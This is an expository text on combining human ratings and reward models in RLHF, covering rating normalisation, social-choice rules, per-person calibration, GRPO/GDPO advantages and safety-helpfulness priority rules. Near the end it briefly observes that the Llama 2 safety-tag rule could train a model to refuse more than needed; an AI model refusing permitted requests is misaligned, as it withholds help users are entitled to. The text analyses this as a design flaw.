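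Working conditions could also bias many annotators at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that people working under prolonged stress may start to reward different answers. For example, suppose rested annotators choose a soothing answer 50% of the time and strained ones 70%, and each group supplies half the labels. The soothing answer then wins 60% of comparisons, and collecting more labels in the same proportions doesn't correct this. If all the annotators are under the same strain, they may agree with one another and repeat their answers reliably, so neither kind of reliability score would reveal the shift.

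This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not measure the effect. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate harmful content, and much less from people who compare chatbot answers. A developer could test the hypothesis by repeating the same comparisons under different conditions, such as before and after a period of work on distressing material. That would require records of workload and previous tasks, which preference datasets usually lack.

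## Putting ratings and rewards on a common scale

Careful and consistent annotators can still have unequal influence if they use the rating scale differently. Suppose two people each score three responses on a 100-point scale, and a developer adds up their scores in three ways.

| Response | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Raw sum | Sum after range normalisation | Sum after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
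| A | 55 | 20 | 75 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 90 | 0.75 | −0.39 |
| C | 45 | 100 | 145 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

Raw sums pick C, because rater 2's scores differ by up to 80 points and rater 1's by only 10. *Range normalisation* stretches each rater's scores so that their worst response gets 0 and their best gets 1:

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score).

Rater 1's scores become 1, 0.5 and 0, and rater 2's become 0, 0.25 and 1, so A and C tie. *Variance normalisation* gives each rater's scores a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

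(score − mean) / standard deviation.

The standard deviations are 4.1 for rater 1 and 34.0 for rater 2. Rater 1's standardised scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and rater 2's are −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so A has the highest combined score.

Only the division by the standard deviation can change the ranking, since subtracting a constant from one rater's scores lowers every response's total equally. Variance normalisation favours A because rater 2 scored B much closer to A than to C, which makes rater 2's standard deviation a larger fraction of the range than rater 1's. The gap between A and C is therefore 2.35 standard deviations for rater 2 and 2.45 for rater 1.

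### Why equal variance might give people an equal say

Philosophers face the same problem when they compare utility between people or ask how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue that each person or theory should have equal influence, and that scaling to equal variance is the best way to achieve this. They focus on moral theories but expect their arguments to apply to people too.

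One of their arguments is geometric. Someone who gives every response the same score has no influence on the choice, so a rater's say can be measured by how far their scores are from a flat set of scores. If we treat scores for n responses as a point in n-dimensional space, the nearest flat set gives every response the rater's mean score. The distance to it is

√( Σ (score − mean)² ) = √n × standard deviation.

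This distance is 7.1 for rater 1 and 58.9 for rater 2. Making the distances equal means making the variances equal.

The result depends on how one measures distance. Summing absolute differences leads to a rule that equalises the average distance from the median, and counting only the largest difference leads to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they accept that this argument is not conclusive.

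Their other argument uses voting power. Suppose we know nothing about what the other raters want, and we slightly increase one rater's weight. The chance that this moves A ahead of B is proportional to the difference between A and B in that rater's normalised scores. The benefit to the rater is also proportional to this difference, so the expected benefit is proportional to its square. For n responses, the squared differences over all pairs add up to n² times the variance, so raters with equal variance gain equally from a little extra weight. If we counted only the chance of changing the result, we would instead equalise the average absolute difference between pairs of responses.

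Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also show how range normalisation can give some raters too much influence. Suppose rater X gives five responses 0 and five 100, while rater Y gives one response 0, one 100, four 45 and four 55. Both ranges are 100 points, so after range normalisation X still has gaps of 100 points on many pairs where Y has gaps of 10. Variance normalisation increases Y's gaps relative to X's by a factor of 2.2.

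### Armstrong's comparison

Armstrong compared five normalisations by their formal properties in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018). The table adds the result each one gives for responses A, B and C.

| Each rater's scores divided by | Winner in the example | Same scale for someone with exactly opposite tastes | Unaffected by copies of a response | Unaffected by irrelevant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
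| Best minus worst (range) | A and C tie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard deviation | A | Yes | No | No |
| Average difference between pairs | A and C tie | Yes | No | No |
| Best minus mean | A | No | No | Yes |
| Mean minus worst | C | No | No | Yes |

Under variance normalisation, adding a copy of A can reverse the ranking of A and C. If the developer adds a reworded version of A that both raters score exactly like A, the standard deviations change to 4.15 and 32.8, and C now beats A by 0.17 to 0.14.

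Irrelevant distinctions affect raters' weights because Armstrong normalises over policies, which specify a response for every situation. Suppose rater 1 cares only about medical prompts, and a developer starts treating medical prompts with and without a final full stop as different situations. A policy can then answer the two kinds differently, so its good and bad choices partly average out. If both kinds are equally common, the standard deviation of rater 1's utility across policies falls by 29%. Variance normalisation then raises rater 1's weight by 41%, even though nothing rater 1 cares about has changed.

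Range normalisation has the best formal properties, but Armstrong has reservations because it's unclear why the worst possible outcome should affect anyone's influence. Armstrong finds "best minus mean" more appealing, since it measures how much better than random an agent can do.

None of the five methods is independent of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the developer adds an insulting response that rater 1 scores 0 and rater 2 scores 20. Neither rater prefers it to any other response, but adding it widens rater 1's range from 10 to 55 points. Rater 1's preference for A over C now counts for much less, and C wins easily under both range and variance normalisation.

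Variance has a practical advantage that the table leaves out. A commenter on Armstrong's post points out that searching all possible actions or policies is often infeasible, and that some form of variance is probably easiest to estimate from a sample. The range of a sample also tends to grow with its size. If ratings follow a bell curve, six of them span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while 100 span about 5. Range normalisation would therefore make the differences between ratings about half as large for an annotator who gave 100 ratings as for one who gave six. The limits of the scale reduce this effect, but it could still matter in PRISM, where participants gave between 6 and 144 ratings each.

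### Normalising within each prompt can hurt everyone

A developer can normalise a rater's scores within each prompt or across all prompts. If a prompt has only two responses, every method in the table puts the same gap between each rater's two scores, so adding the scores amounts to a majority vote.

Majority votes can produce cycles. Suppose 40% of people rank three responses C, B, A from best to worst, 30% rank them A, C, B, and 30% rank them B, A, C. In pairwise votes, B beats A with 70%, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any statistical normalisation within each choice can produce such cycles, which is one reason they prefer to normalise over all choices.

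*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson, 2022) describes a more serious problem. Its example is a person unsure which of two moral theories is right, but the same numbers apply to two groups of users and two equally common prompts.

| | Share of those asking | Value of the bold answer | Value of the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, group 1 | 60% | 5 | 4 |
| Prompt 1, group 2 | 40% | 1 | 4 |
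| Prompt 2, group 1 | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Prompt 2, group 2 | 60% | 5 | 4 |

Normalising within each prompt gives every user the same gap between the two answers, so the bold answer wins 60–40 on both prompts. Each group then gets 5 on 60% of its prompts and 1 on the rest, an average of 3.4. Choosing the cautious answer both times would give each group 4. Gustafsson shows that range normalisation, variance normalisation and the Borda count all lead to this mistake.

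Normalising over both prompts together solves the problem here. Each group gives the four answers the values 5, 4, 4 and 1 in some order, so both groups get the same scale and the cautious answer wins. Gustafsson objects to such wider comparisons because the range or variance over all possible options may be undefined, and because comparing only the options in a planned sequence can make a choice depend on options that are no longer available.

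These objections apply less strongly to a developer, who chooses one policy for a known list of prompts before anyone uses the policy. The developer must still choose which prompts and responses to include in the list, and this choice affects each rater's weight.

### When some people really do care more

Normalisation removes differences in the size of people's scores, whatever caused them. Rater 2 may like to use the whole scale, or response A could do rater 2 serious harm. In the second case, C, which had the highest raw sum, was the right choice.

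Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three reasons to normalise. One might believe people's preferences are equally strong. One might accept that they differ in strength but think it unfair to let people with extreme preferences dominate. Or one might think there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, but that people still need a common scale to reach agreement. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also discuss the objection that one can treat a person unfairly but not a moral theory. If that is right, the case for an equal say is stronger for annotators than for moral theories, which they mainly discuss.

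Normalising over all prompts preserves some of the difference in intensity. Suppose one student scores two answers about financial aid at 100 and 0, and the answers in each of nine other pairs at 55 and 45. A richer student scores all ten pairs at 55 and 45. The next table shows the gap between the first student's two scores divided by the gap between the richer student's.

| | Financial aid | Other prompts |
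|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 10 | 1 |
| Normalised over all prompts | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Normalised within each prompt | 1 | 1 |

With normalisation over all prompts, the first student has three times the richer student's influence on the question that matters most to them, but less influence on everything else. This seems a reasonable compromise for a developer who cares about intensity but distrusts differences in how people use the scale. A developer who wants to maximise average utility and has good reason to trust the raw scores should not normalise them.

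### Comparisons cannot separate intensity from consistency

Switching from ratings to comparisons does not reveal which annotator cares more, because choices depend only on the product of an annotator's precision and the utility difference. An annotator with a precision of 2 and a utility difference of 0.5 chooses the better response 73% of the time, as does one with a precision of 0.5 and a utility difference of 2. Repeating the question does not help, because the chance of repeating a choice depends on the same product.

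For example, X picks the brief answer over the detailed one in 95% of comparisons, and Y picks the detailed answer in 73%. The log odds are 2.94 for X's preference and 1.00 for Y's. The right way to combine them depends on why X's choices are more consistent.

| Assumption | Suitable method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X cares more than Y, and both are equally precise | Average the log odds | Brief answer ahead by 0.97 |
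| X is more precise than Y, and both care equally | Normalise, then average | Tie |
| One answer is correct, and X is right 95% of the time and Y 73% | Weight one vote from each by reliability | 88% probability that the brief answer is correct |

Reliability weighting gives more weight to comparisons from consistent annotators, but normalising each annotator's fitted rewards removes the differences in consistency. A developer who applies the weighting and then normalises may therefore undo the weighting. In *DARC*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a related point about learned reward models, which are often identifiable only up to a shift and a change of units.

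To separate precision from intensity, a developer needs a reference point from outside the comparisons. One option is to include pairs on which everyone plausibly has the same utility difference, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to a simple question. If X's log odds on these pairs are three times Y's, X is three times as precise. A reader of Armstrong's post suggests instead treating one dollar as equally valuable under every theory. A follow-up comment warns that this gives strange results for a theory under which dollars have almost no value, because everything else then looks enormously valuable.

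### PEBS: a slope and an offset for each person

Instead of making everyone's variance equal, PEBS, the method that Raj tested on PRISM, estimates how each person turns the quality of a response into a score. It starts with a reward model r trained on everyone's comparisons and assumes that person j's score for a response is

score = α_j · r + β_j + noise.

The slope α_j shows how many points the person adds for each unit of reward, and the offset β_j reflects how generous the person is overall. With only a few ratings per person, a fitted line depends heavily on chance. PEBS therefore pulls each estimate towards the population average:

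final slope = ω · (person's own slope) + (1 − ω) · (population slope), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true slopes across people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. Subtracting the average V from the variance of the fitted slopes gives an estimate of τ². The same formula applies to the offsets.

On PRISM, the offsets have a τ² of 115.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 23.5 points, so V is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings. Suppose a person's fitted offset is 20 points above average. With 6 ratings, ω is 0.56 and PEBS moves the offset to 11 points above average. With 100 ratings, ω is 0.95 and PEBS moves it only to 19.

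The next table gives the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 1,394 participants.

| Method | Error in points | Change from one line for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model without calibration | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everybody | 25.52 | – |
| Separate line for each person, no shrinkage | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from adjusting the offset, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting the slope alone. A developer who trains on comparisons already gets most of this benefit, because offsets cancel in a comparison.

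PEBS almost never changes which of two responses a person is predicted to prefer, because a line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order and only one participant had a slightly negative final slope. Pair accuracy was 68.34% with and without PEBS. PEBS can change the size of the differences between rewards, which affects later training. Doubling the reward has the same effect there as halving the penalty β for drifting from the reference model.

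Raj also used the corrected rewards to relabel preference pairs, then trained new models on those pairs with DPO. This raised accuracy on new users by 8.8 points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. The calibration may have contributed little to this improvement. If one person scored both responses in a pair, an uncorrected reward model would give the pair the same label as the corrected one, so the gain could come from replacing noisy human labels with the model's predictions.

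The improvement from PEBS fell from 8.58% to 5.88% under a stricter test, in which Raj held out whole conversations. PEBS needs about five ratings per person, and with three it did worse than fitting a single line to everybody. It made predictions worse for 28% of people. PEBS pulls estimates furthest towards the average for people with few ratings, so Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities when unusual views matter.

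PEBS also failed badly with some base models in a test on HelpSteer2. This dataset doesn't identify its annotators, so Raj treated five rated qualities, such as coherence and verbosity, as five raters. With models trained to predict coherence, PEBS cut the error by 42% for Phi-3-medium, but increased it by 171% for Llama-3-8B and by 110% for Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi models' predictions varied very little, which makes it hard to estimate a slope. The test shows that PEBS depends on a reward model that distinguishes between responses, but it provides little evidence about people's rating habits. On the human ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS helped with all three reward models that Raj tried.

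PEBS predicts each person's scores but does not combine them. A developer could combine them by inverting each person's line and averaging (score − β_j)/α_j across people. This assumes that a steep slope reflects how a person uses the scale, but it may reflect strong preferences. Raj analysed PRISM and attributes the variation in slopes mainly to differences in people's values rather than noise in their ratings, so dividing by the slope could remove real information.

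### Standardising separately trained rewards

Reward models can also differ in scale. A developer might train one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, or one for each group of annotators, and then use them all in reinforcement learning. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt, adds up their weighted rewards and standardises the totals:

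R = Σ w_k r_k, advantage = (R − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, points out that the rewards with the highest variance can dominate the total even if the developer gave the others substantial weights. If raters 1 and 2 were reward models and A, B and C were the sampled responses, the advantages would be −0.94, −0.44 and 1.38. Training would favour C, which also has the highest raw sum.

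*GDPO* (2026) standardises each reward before adding them:

advantage = Σ_k (r_k − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is variance normalisation within each prompt, and it gives A, B and C advantages of 0.24, −0.39 and 0.15. A final step rescales the advantages over the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

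GDPO also distinguishes between winning on one reward and winning on several, which GRPO can fail to do. Suppose a developer samples two responses and scores each on two rewards, which are either 0 or 1. If the second response wins on one reward and ties at 0 on the other, the totals are 0 and 1. If it wins on both, they are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both cases. GDPO gives the same advantages in the first case, but −1.41 and 1.41 in the second. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) calls GRPO's loss of information "reward collapse".

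GRPO has another problem when rewards conflict. If one reward rises about as much as another falls, their sum hardly varies. Dividing by the tiny standard deviation then turns noise into large advantages, as *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains. GDPO avoids this by measuring each reward's spread separately.

Standardising each reward separately can still exaggerate trivial differences in one of them. Suppose a safety model scores seven responses at 0.50 and one at 0.51. If the constant ε is negligible, the last response gets a standardised safety reward of 2.6, the same as if its score were 1.50. ε helps only when the scores are so close that their standard deviation is about as small as ε or smaller.

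Gustafsson's objection applies here too. If the two groups in his case were two equally weighted reward models, GDPO would score the bold and cautious answers equally on each prompt. Yet always choosing the cautious answer would earn an average reward of 4 from each model, compared with 3 for always choosing the bold one. A developer could avoid both problems by dividing each reward by its standard deviation over a large, fixed set of prompts. Large differences on one prompt would then count for more than small differences on another.

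A response's standardised rewards also depend on the other responses sampled with it, as Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *GPDPO*, a method based on dominance between responses. In 16% of cases with two rewards and 27% with three, increasing the group from 4 responses to 64 changed whether a response's standardised rewards had opposite signs.

### Weights based on entropy

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, combine rewards by giving less weight to those whose ratings are spread evenly over many values. They measure this spread by the entropy H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of ratings at each value. Rule k then gets a weight proportional to

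e^(−H_k/τ), with τ = 2.

Entropies of 1 and 2, for example, give weights of 62% and 38%.

The language model Llama3-70B rated responses from two human preference datasets on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. The higher the entropy of a rule's ratings, the less often those ratings favoured the response that people had preferred. The correlation between entropy and this accuracy was −0.84 in one dataset and −0.96 in the other.

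A reward model with entropy weights scored 88.5% on the safety part of RewardBench, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights chosen by a small trained network. Most of the improvement over equal weights came from one of the five sets of test questions, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With another base model, entropy weights scored 83.1% and equal weights 77.7%.

The correlation comes from only ten rules and one language model's main set of ratings, and low entropy need not mean high accuracy. A rule that gives every response the same score has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, while a rule that ranks responses perfectly and uses the whole scale evenly has the highest possible entropy. Li and colleagues prove that training gives little weight to "maximally entropic" rules, but they define these as rules that do not rate correct responses above incorrect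 ones, so they have shown only that uninformative rules get little weight.

Entropy weights also don't correct differences in scale. Raters 1 and 2 each give three different scores, so they have the same entropy and would get equal weights. C would then win, as it did with raw sums. Applied to human annotators, this method would give less weight to people who make fine distinctions and more to those who give nearly everything the same score.

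### Combining a reward model for each person

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, learn a separate reward function for each person. All the functions use the same features of a response, which the method learns from everyone's data, but each person has their own weights for these features. To train a single language model, they combine the N people's rewards into one:

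combined reward = (1/α) · log( (1/N) Σ e^(α r_i) ).

This becomes the average reward as α approaches 0, and the reward of the worst-off person as α falls towards minus infinity. Values in between favour responses that nobody strongly dislikes.

For example, one person values a response at 2 and another values it at 0, while both value a second response at 0.8. The first response has the higher average, 1 against 0.8. With α = −1, the second scores higher, 0.80 against 0.57.

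This choice depends on the scale of the rewards. If we divide all the rewards by 10 and keep α at −1, the first response wins again. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards changes nothing, but adding 5 to all of the second person's rewards also makes the first response win, by 2.64 to 1.49. We can't infer such constants from comparisons, so a developer has to fix the zero point and the units of each person's rewards before choosing α, whereas taking the average requires only common units.

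### Exaggeration and how to discourage it

People who know how a developer combines scores may misreport their own. In the opening example, rater 1 could report 100, 50 and 0 instead of 55, 50 and 45. A would then beat C by 120 to 100 in the raw sums. Range and variance normalisation stop this kind of exaggeration from affecting the result, because rescaling undoes any uniform stretching of a rater's scores.

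More selective misreporting can still benefit a rater. Rater 2 prefers C, but A wins under variance normalisation. Rater 2 can turn that win into a three-way tie by scoring B at 60 instead of 40. Armstrong notes that no reasonable normalisation is completely immune to lying.

Protecting the worst-off can make exaggeration especially effective. Park and colleagues consider people who report, as percentages, how strongly they favour each of two answers. The combining rule takes the lowest percentage that anyone gives each answer, then rescales the two figures to add up to 100%. Suppose one person's honest view is 60% for the first answer and 40% for the second, while everyone else reports 20% and 80%. The lowest figures are 20% and 40%, so the combined result is 33% and 67%. If that person claims 87% and 13% instead, the lowest figures are 20% and 13%, and the result is the 60% and 40% they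 wanted, however many people disagree.

Their remedy charges each person for the effect of their report on others. The developer chooses the combined result that minimises its total distance from everyone's reports. Each person then pays

(the others' total distance from the actual result) − (the lowest total distance the others could have had without this person).

Suppose we measure distance by writing percentages as decimals and squaring the difference between them. Four people give the first answer 20%, and a fifth person's honest figure is 60%. The combined result is the average of the five reports.

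| Fifth person's report | Combined result | Distance from honest view | Charge | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28% | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.128 |
| 100% | 36% | 0.058 | 0.102 | 0.160 |

If the fifth person exaggerates, the result moves closer to their view, but their charge rises by more than they gain. Park and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the best strategy under this scheme, whatever the others report.

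The proof assumes that people care about the charge exactly as much as about the distance between the result and their own view. Someone who minds the charge only a tenth as much would do better by exaggerating, with a total loss of 0.068 compared with 0.105 for honesty. Someone must also collect the charges. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could do this through taxes, or that AI companies could adjust annotators' pay.

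## Dominance rules: unanimity, majority and priority

Adding people's scores requires common units, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Dominance rules avoid this problem by using only the order in which each source ranks the responses. They settle a comparison when every source agrees, when a majority agrees, or when a source with priority has judged it. Multiplying one annotator's scores by 100 doesn't affect any of these conditions, so annotators gain nothing by exaggerating this way.

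### Unanimity

If every source prefers response A to response B, A should get the higher reward. Economists call this requirement *Pareto optimality*. A related term, *Pareto dominance*, also allows for ties. A dominates B if no source ranks A lower and at least one ranks it higher.

Pooling meets the unanimity requirement if each response can take any reward, because it then ranks responses by Borda count, and a response that everyone prefers to another has the higher count. But a real reward model has to calculate rewards from features of the text. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model whose reward is a weighted sum of features can reverse a unanimous preference.

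The next example follows their construction. Two-thirds of annotators value a response at the sum of its two features, and one-third value it at the negative of its first feature. Everyone ranks all the responses, and a developer fits a linear Bradley-Terry model to the resulting comparisons. The data also contain near-copies of A and B, each with a first feature 0.01 lower than the original's.

| Response | Features | Value to the majority | Value to the minority | Fitted reward |
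|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C′ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Everyone prefers C′ to C, but C′ gets the lower reward. The two groups disagree about A, B and C, and the best compromise is a reward of about 0.46 times the first feature plus 0.02 times the second. C′ has a lower value than C on the first feature, so its reward is lower. The unanimous comparison does little to correct this, because C and C′ have such similar features that the pair adds about 0.69 to the loss whichever one the model ranks higher.

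The fitted model also contradicts the majority, even though a linear reward could reproduce the majority's whole ranking, including C′ above C. It therefore violates what Ge and colleagues call *pairwise majority consistency*, which requires the fitted model to match the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can.

A gap of 0.004 is harmless, but the model makes the same error on responses outside the data. A response with features (−1, 2) would be worth 1 to both groups but get a reward of −0.41. With β = 0.1, later training would cut the odds of writing it instead of C by a factor of about 60.

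More data would not help, since everyone in the example has already ranked every response. The theorem applies to every convex loss that rises with the size of an error, including the usual cross-entropy loss.

### Majority-based alternatives

Ge and colleagues first tried a modified loss that penalises the model when it contradicts the majority on a pair, regardless of how large the majority is. This loss always reproduces the majority's ranking when a linear reward can do so.

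Any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate unanimity, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. Ge and colleagues construct a case in which no linear reward can reproduce all the majorities, so the rule must reverse at least one. Whichever ranking it returns, some set of annotators could produce the same majorities and all disagree with one of the reversals.

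Their solution adds unanimity as a constraint. Each response gets a *Copeland score*, the number of other responses that it beats by majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it takes the responses that some linear reward could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the highest Copeland score. The resulting ranking respects unanimity and matches the majority's ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it.

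The number of small linear programs the method must solve grows with the square of the number of responses, so 1,000 responses could require roughly a million. The method also only ranks the responses, without giving the distances between them that later training needs. Ge and colleagues present their results as a way to examine training methods and did not try to outperform existing ones.

### Richer models and better-balanced data

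*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models if their size is fixed. This holds for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded parameters. Three voters and two features are enough for a counterexample.

The counterexamples need more responses as the model grows. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that deeper networks and transformers can fail too. Neither their paper nor the one by Ge and colleagues measures how often a trained reward model reverses a unanimous preference.

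Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failures by comparing the size of the fitted rewards to a budget. When annotators disagree, large reward differences increase the loss because they make every dissenting label very unlikely. This limits how far training can separate the responses' rewards, and the separation goes where it reduces the loss most. Common kinds of comparison and pairs with very different features have the most influence, while the pair C and C′ in the example above has almost none.

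This suggests changing the data instead of the model. The difference between two responses' features gives their comparison a direction and a length. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear model respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, have equal length, and come from voters of whom at least two differ. The guarantee extends to responses outside the training data. Uniform coverage is not enough if the lengths vary with direction.

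The lengths are easy to equalise by dividing each difference between feature vectors by its length before calculating the loss. Making the directions uniform is much harder. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest using principal component analysis to find over-represented directions, then reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. But a language model's features can have thousands of dimensions, and its responses cover them very unevenly. Ordinary reward-model training also changes the features, whereas the proof assumes they are fixed.

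Even ideal data do not guarantee majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this matters, because majority consistency can make the result jump from one group's preferences to the other's when a group's share passes 50%. Many developers would prefer a gradual change.

Unanimity is also a more useful requirement when the voters are a few principles than when they are many people. If ten annotators each independently prefer the better response 75% of the time, they all agree on only 6% of pairs. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore treat principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the voters. A violation then means that a response that is worse on every principle gets the higher reward.

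### Majority and ranked pairs

Majority rules can settle pairs on which people disagree, but the majorities may form a cycle. Suppose nine annotators rank three responses. Four rank them A, B, C from best to worst, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

*Ranked pairs*, a voting rule that Tideman published in 1987, accepts the majorities from strongest to weakest and skips any that would complete a cycle:

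1. Accept B over C (7–2).
2. Accept A over B (6–3).
3. Skip C over A (5–4), because A is already above B and B above C.

The resulting ranking is A, B, C. The Borda count instead ties A and B, because each wins 10 of its 18 votes against the other responses, while C wins 7. A pooled Bradley-Terry model would give A and B the same reward and put C 0.45 lower.

Near-copies of a response distort ranked pairs less than they distort the Borda count. In the earlier example, adding a reworded copy of Z moved Y ahead of X under the Borda count. Ranked pairs keeps X first because X still beats every other response by 60% to 40%.

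OpenAssistant, a volunteer project that built an open dataset for training chatbots, used a version of this rule. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. Several people independently ranked the replies to each message, and the project merged their rankings with ranked pairs. If two people rank the replies A, B, C and one ranks them B, A, C, the rule first accepts A over C and B over C (3–0 each), then A over B (2–1).

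Ranked pairs may have made little difference in practice. The collection settings changed over time, but the ones Köpf and colleagues list require three rankings and allow at most two replies per message. With two replies, ranked pairs is the same as a majority vote. With three annotators and three replies, every majority in a cycle is 2–1, so there is no weakest majority to drop and the tie must be broken arbitrarily. A cycle would occur in about 6% of such cases if people ranked at random.

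OpenAssistant had good reason to use majorities, because its guidelines required volunteers to rank replies by how well they followed the project's rules, not by personal beliefs. A minority ranking was therefore more likely to be a mistake than it would be in a survey of people's values.

A merged ranking no longer shows how strong each majority was. In the example with nine annotators, the reward model would learn that A is better than C, although five of the nine prefer C. The training signal would be the same as for a pair on which all nine agree.

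### Priority

Under a priority rule, one source decides and the others only break its ties. Mathematicians call such an order *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. A developer might let experts overrule a crowd, or compare responses on helpfulness only if they are equally safe.

Meta used a version of this rule in 2023. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its researchers trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, partly because the tension between the two goals might confuse a single model. They combined the two scores as follows:

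reward = safety score, if the prompt has a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15;
reward = helpfulness score, otherwise.

On Meta's safety test, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. For the other 45%, the safety score had no effect unless the prompt had a tag. The rule also makes the reward jump at the threshold. If a response to an untagged prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.95, raising its safety score from 0.14 to 0.16 raises its reward from 0.14 to 0.95.

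*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a smoother rule that OpenAI used for GPT-5. The rule multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1. A safety score of 0 therefore works as a veto, while a borderline score only reduces the reward. The helpfulness score also gives credit for safe alternatives and well-explained refusals.

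The table applies four rules to invented responses to a risky request without a safety tag.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Average | Llama 2 rule | Product | Strict priority for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 4th |
| Partial instructions | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 3rd |
| General overview | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1st |
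| Bare refusal | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2nd |

Averaging gives full instructions almost as high a reward as a refusal. The Llama 2 rule favours partial instructions, which score above its safety threshold. Multiplying the scores ranks the general overview first, as strict priority does, but places partial instructions above a bare refusal.

If the prompt had a safety tag, the Llama 2 rule would give the overview and the refusal the same reward, because helpfulness would not count. This could teach a model to refuse more than it needs to.

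Yuan and colleagues compared their method with training that rewards correct refusals, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT. In an experiment that kept the rest of the training the same, their method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and did about as well on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. It also made safe answers more helpful. The experiment tested the whole method, so it doesn't show whether multiplying the scores works better than combining them another way.

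Developers can also use a hierarchy to build the comparisons themselves. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) does this for legal answers, after a language model labels them for answer behaviour, faithfulness, correctness and completeness. One wrong label near the top of a hierarchy can override everything below it, but when three other models relabelled all 2,400 responses, 91.7% of the pairs kept their direction and only 1.2% reversed.

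### When a large weight amounts to priority

A weighted sum has the same effect as a priority rule if the weights are far enough apart. Earlier, an annotator with 90% accuracy outvoted two with 60% for this reason. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives the standard weights for m ranked objectives:

w_i = B^(m − i), with B sufficiently large.

For three objectives with whole-number scores from 0 to 10, B = 11 is large enough and gives weights of 121, 11 and 1. A response with scores of 5, 0 and 0 beats one with 4, 10 and 10, 605 to 604. With B = 10, the first response would lose, 500 to 510.

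When scores are continuous, no weight is large enough to guarantee strict priority, as *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) proves for robot motion planning. If safety has 1,000 times the weight of helpfulness and both scores run from 0 to 1, helpfulness can still outweigh a safety difference smaller than 0.001. This is an advantage for reward models, because their scores almost never tie exactly. Under strict priority, safety would decide nearly every comparison, even when the difference was a meaningless 0.0001.

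The same reasoning applies to weights on comparisons. In the two-dataset example, 60% of A's 9,000 comparisons and 20% of B's 1,000 favour the brief answer. If each B comparison has 100 times the weight of an A comparison, the fitted share is 23%, close to B's own 20%, and the effective sample size is about 1,200. A's comparisons have almost no influence on questions that B also covers, but a flexible model can still learn from A on prompts that B does not cover. The large weight therefore works much like a rule that uses only B's comparisons wherever they exist.

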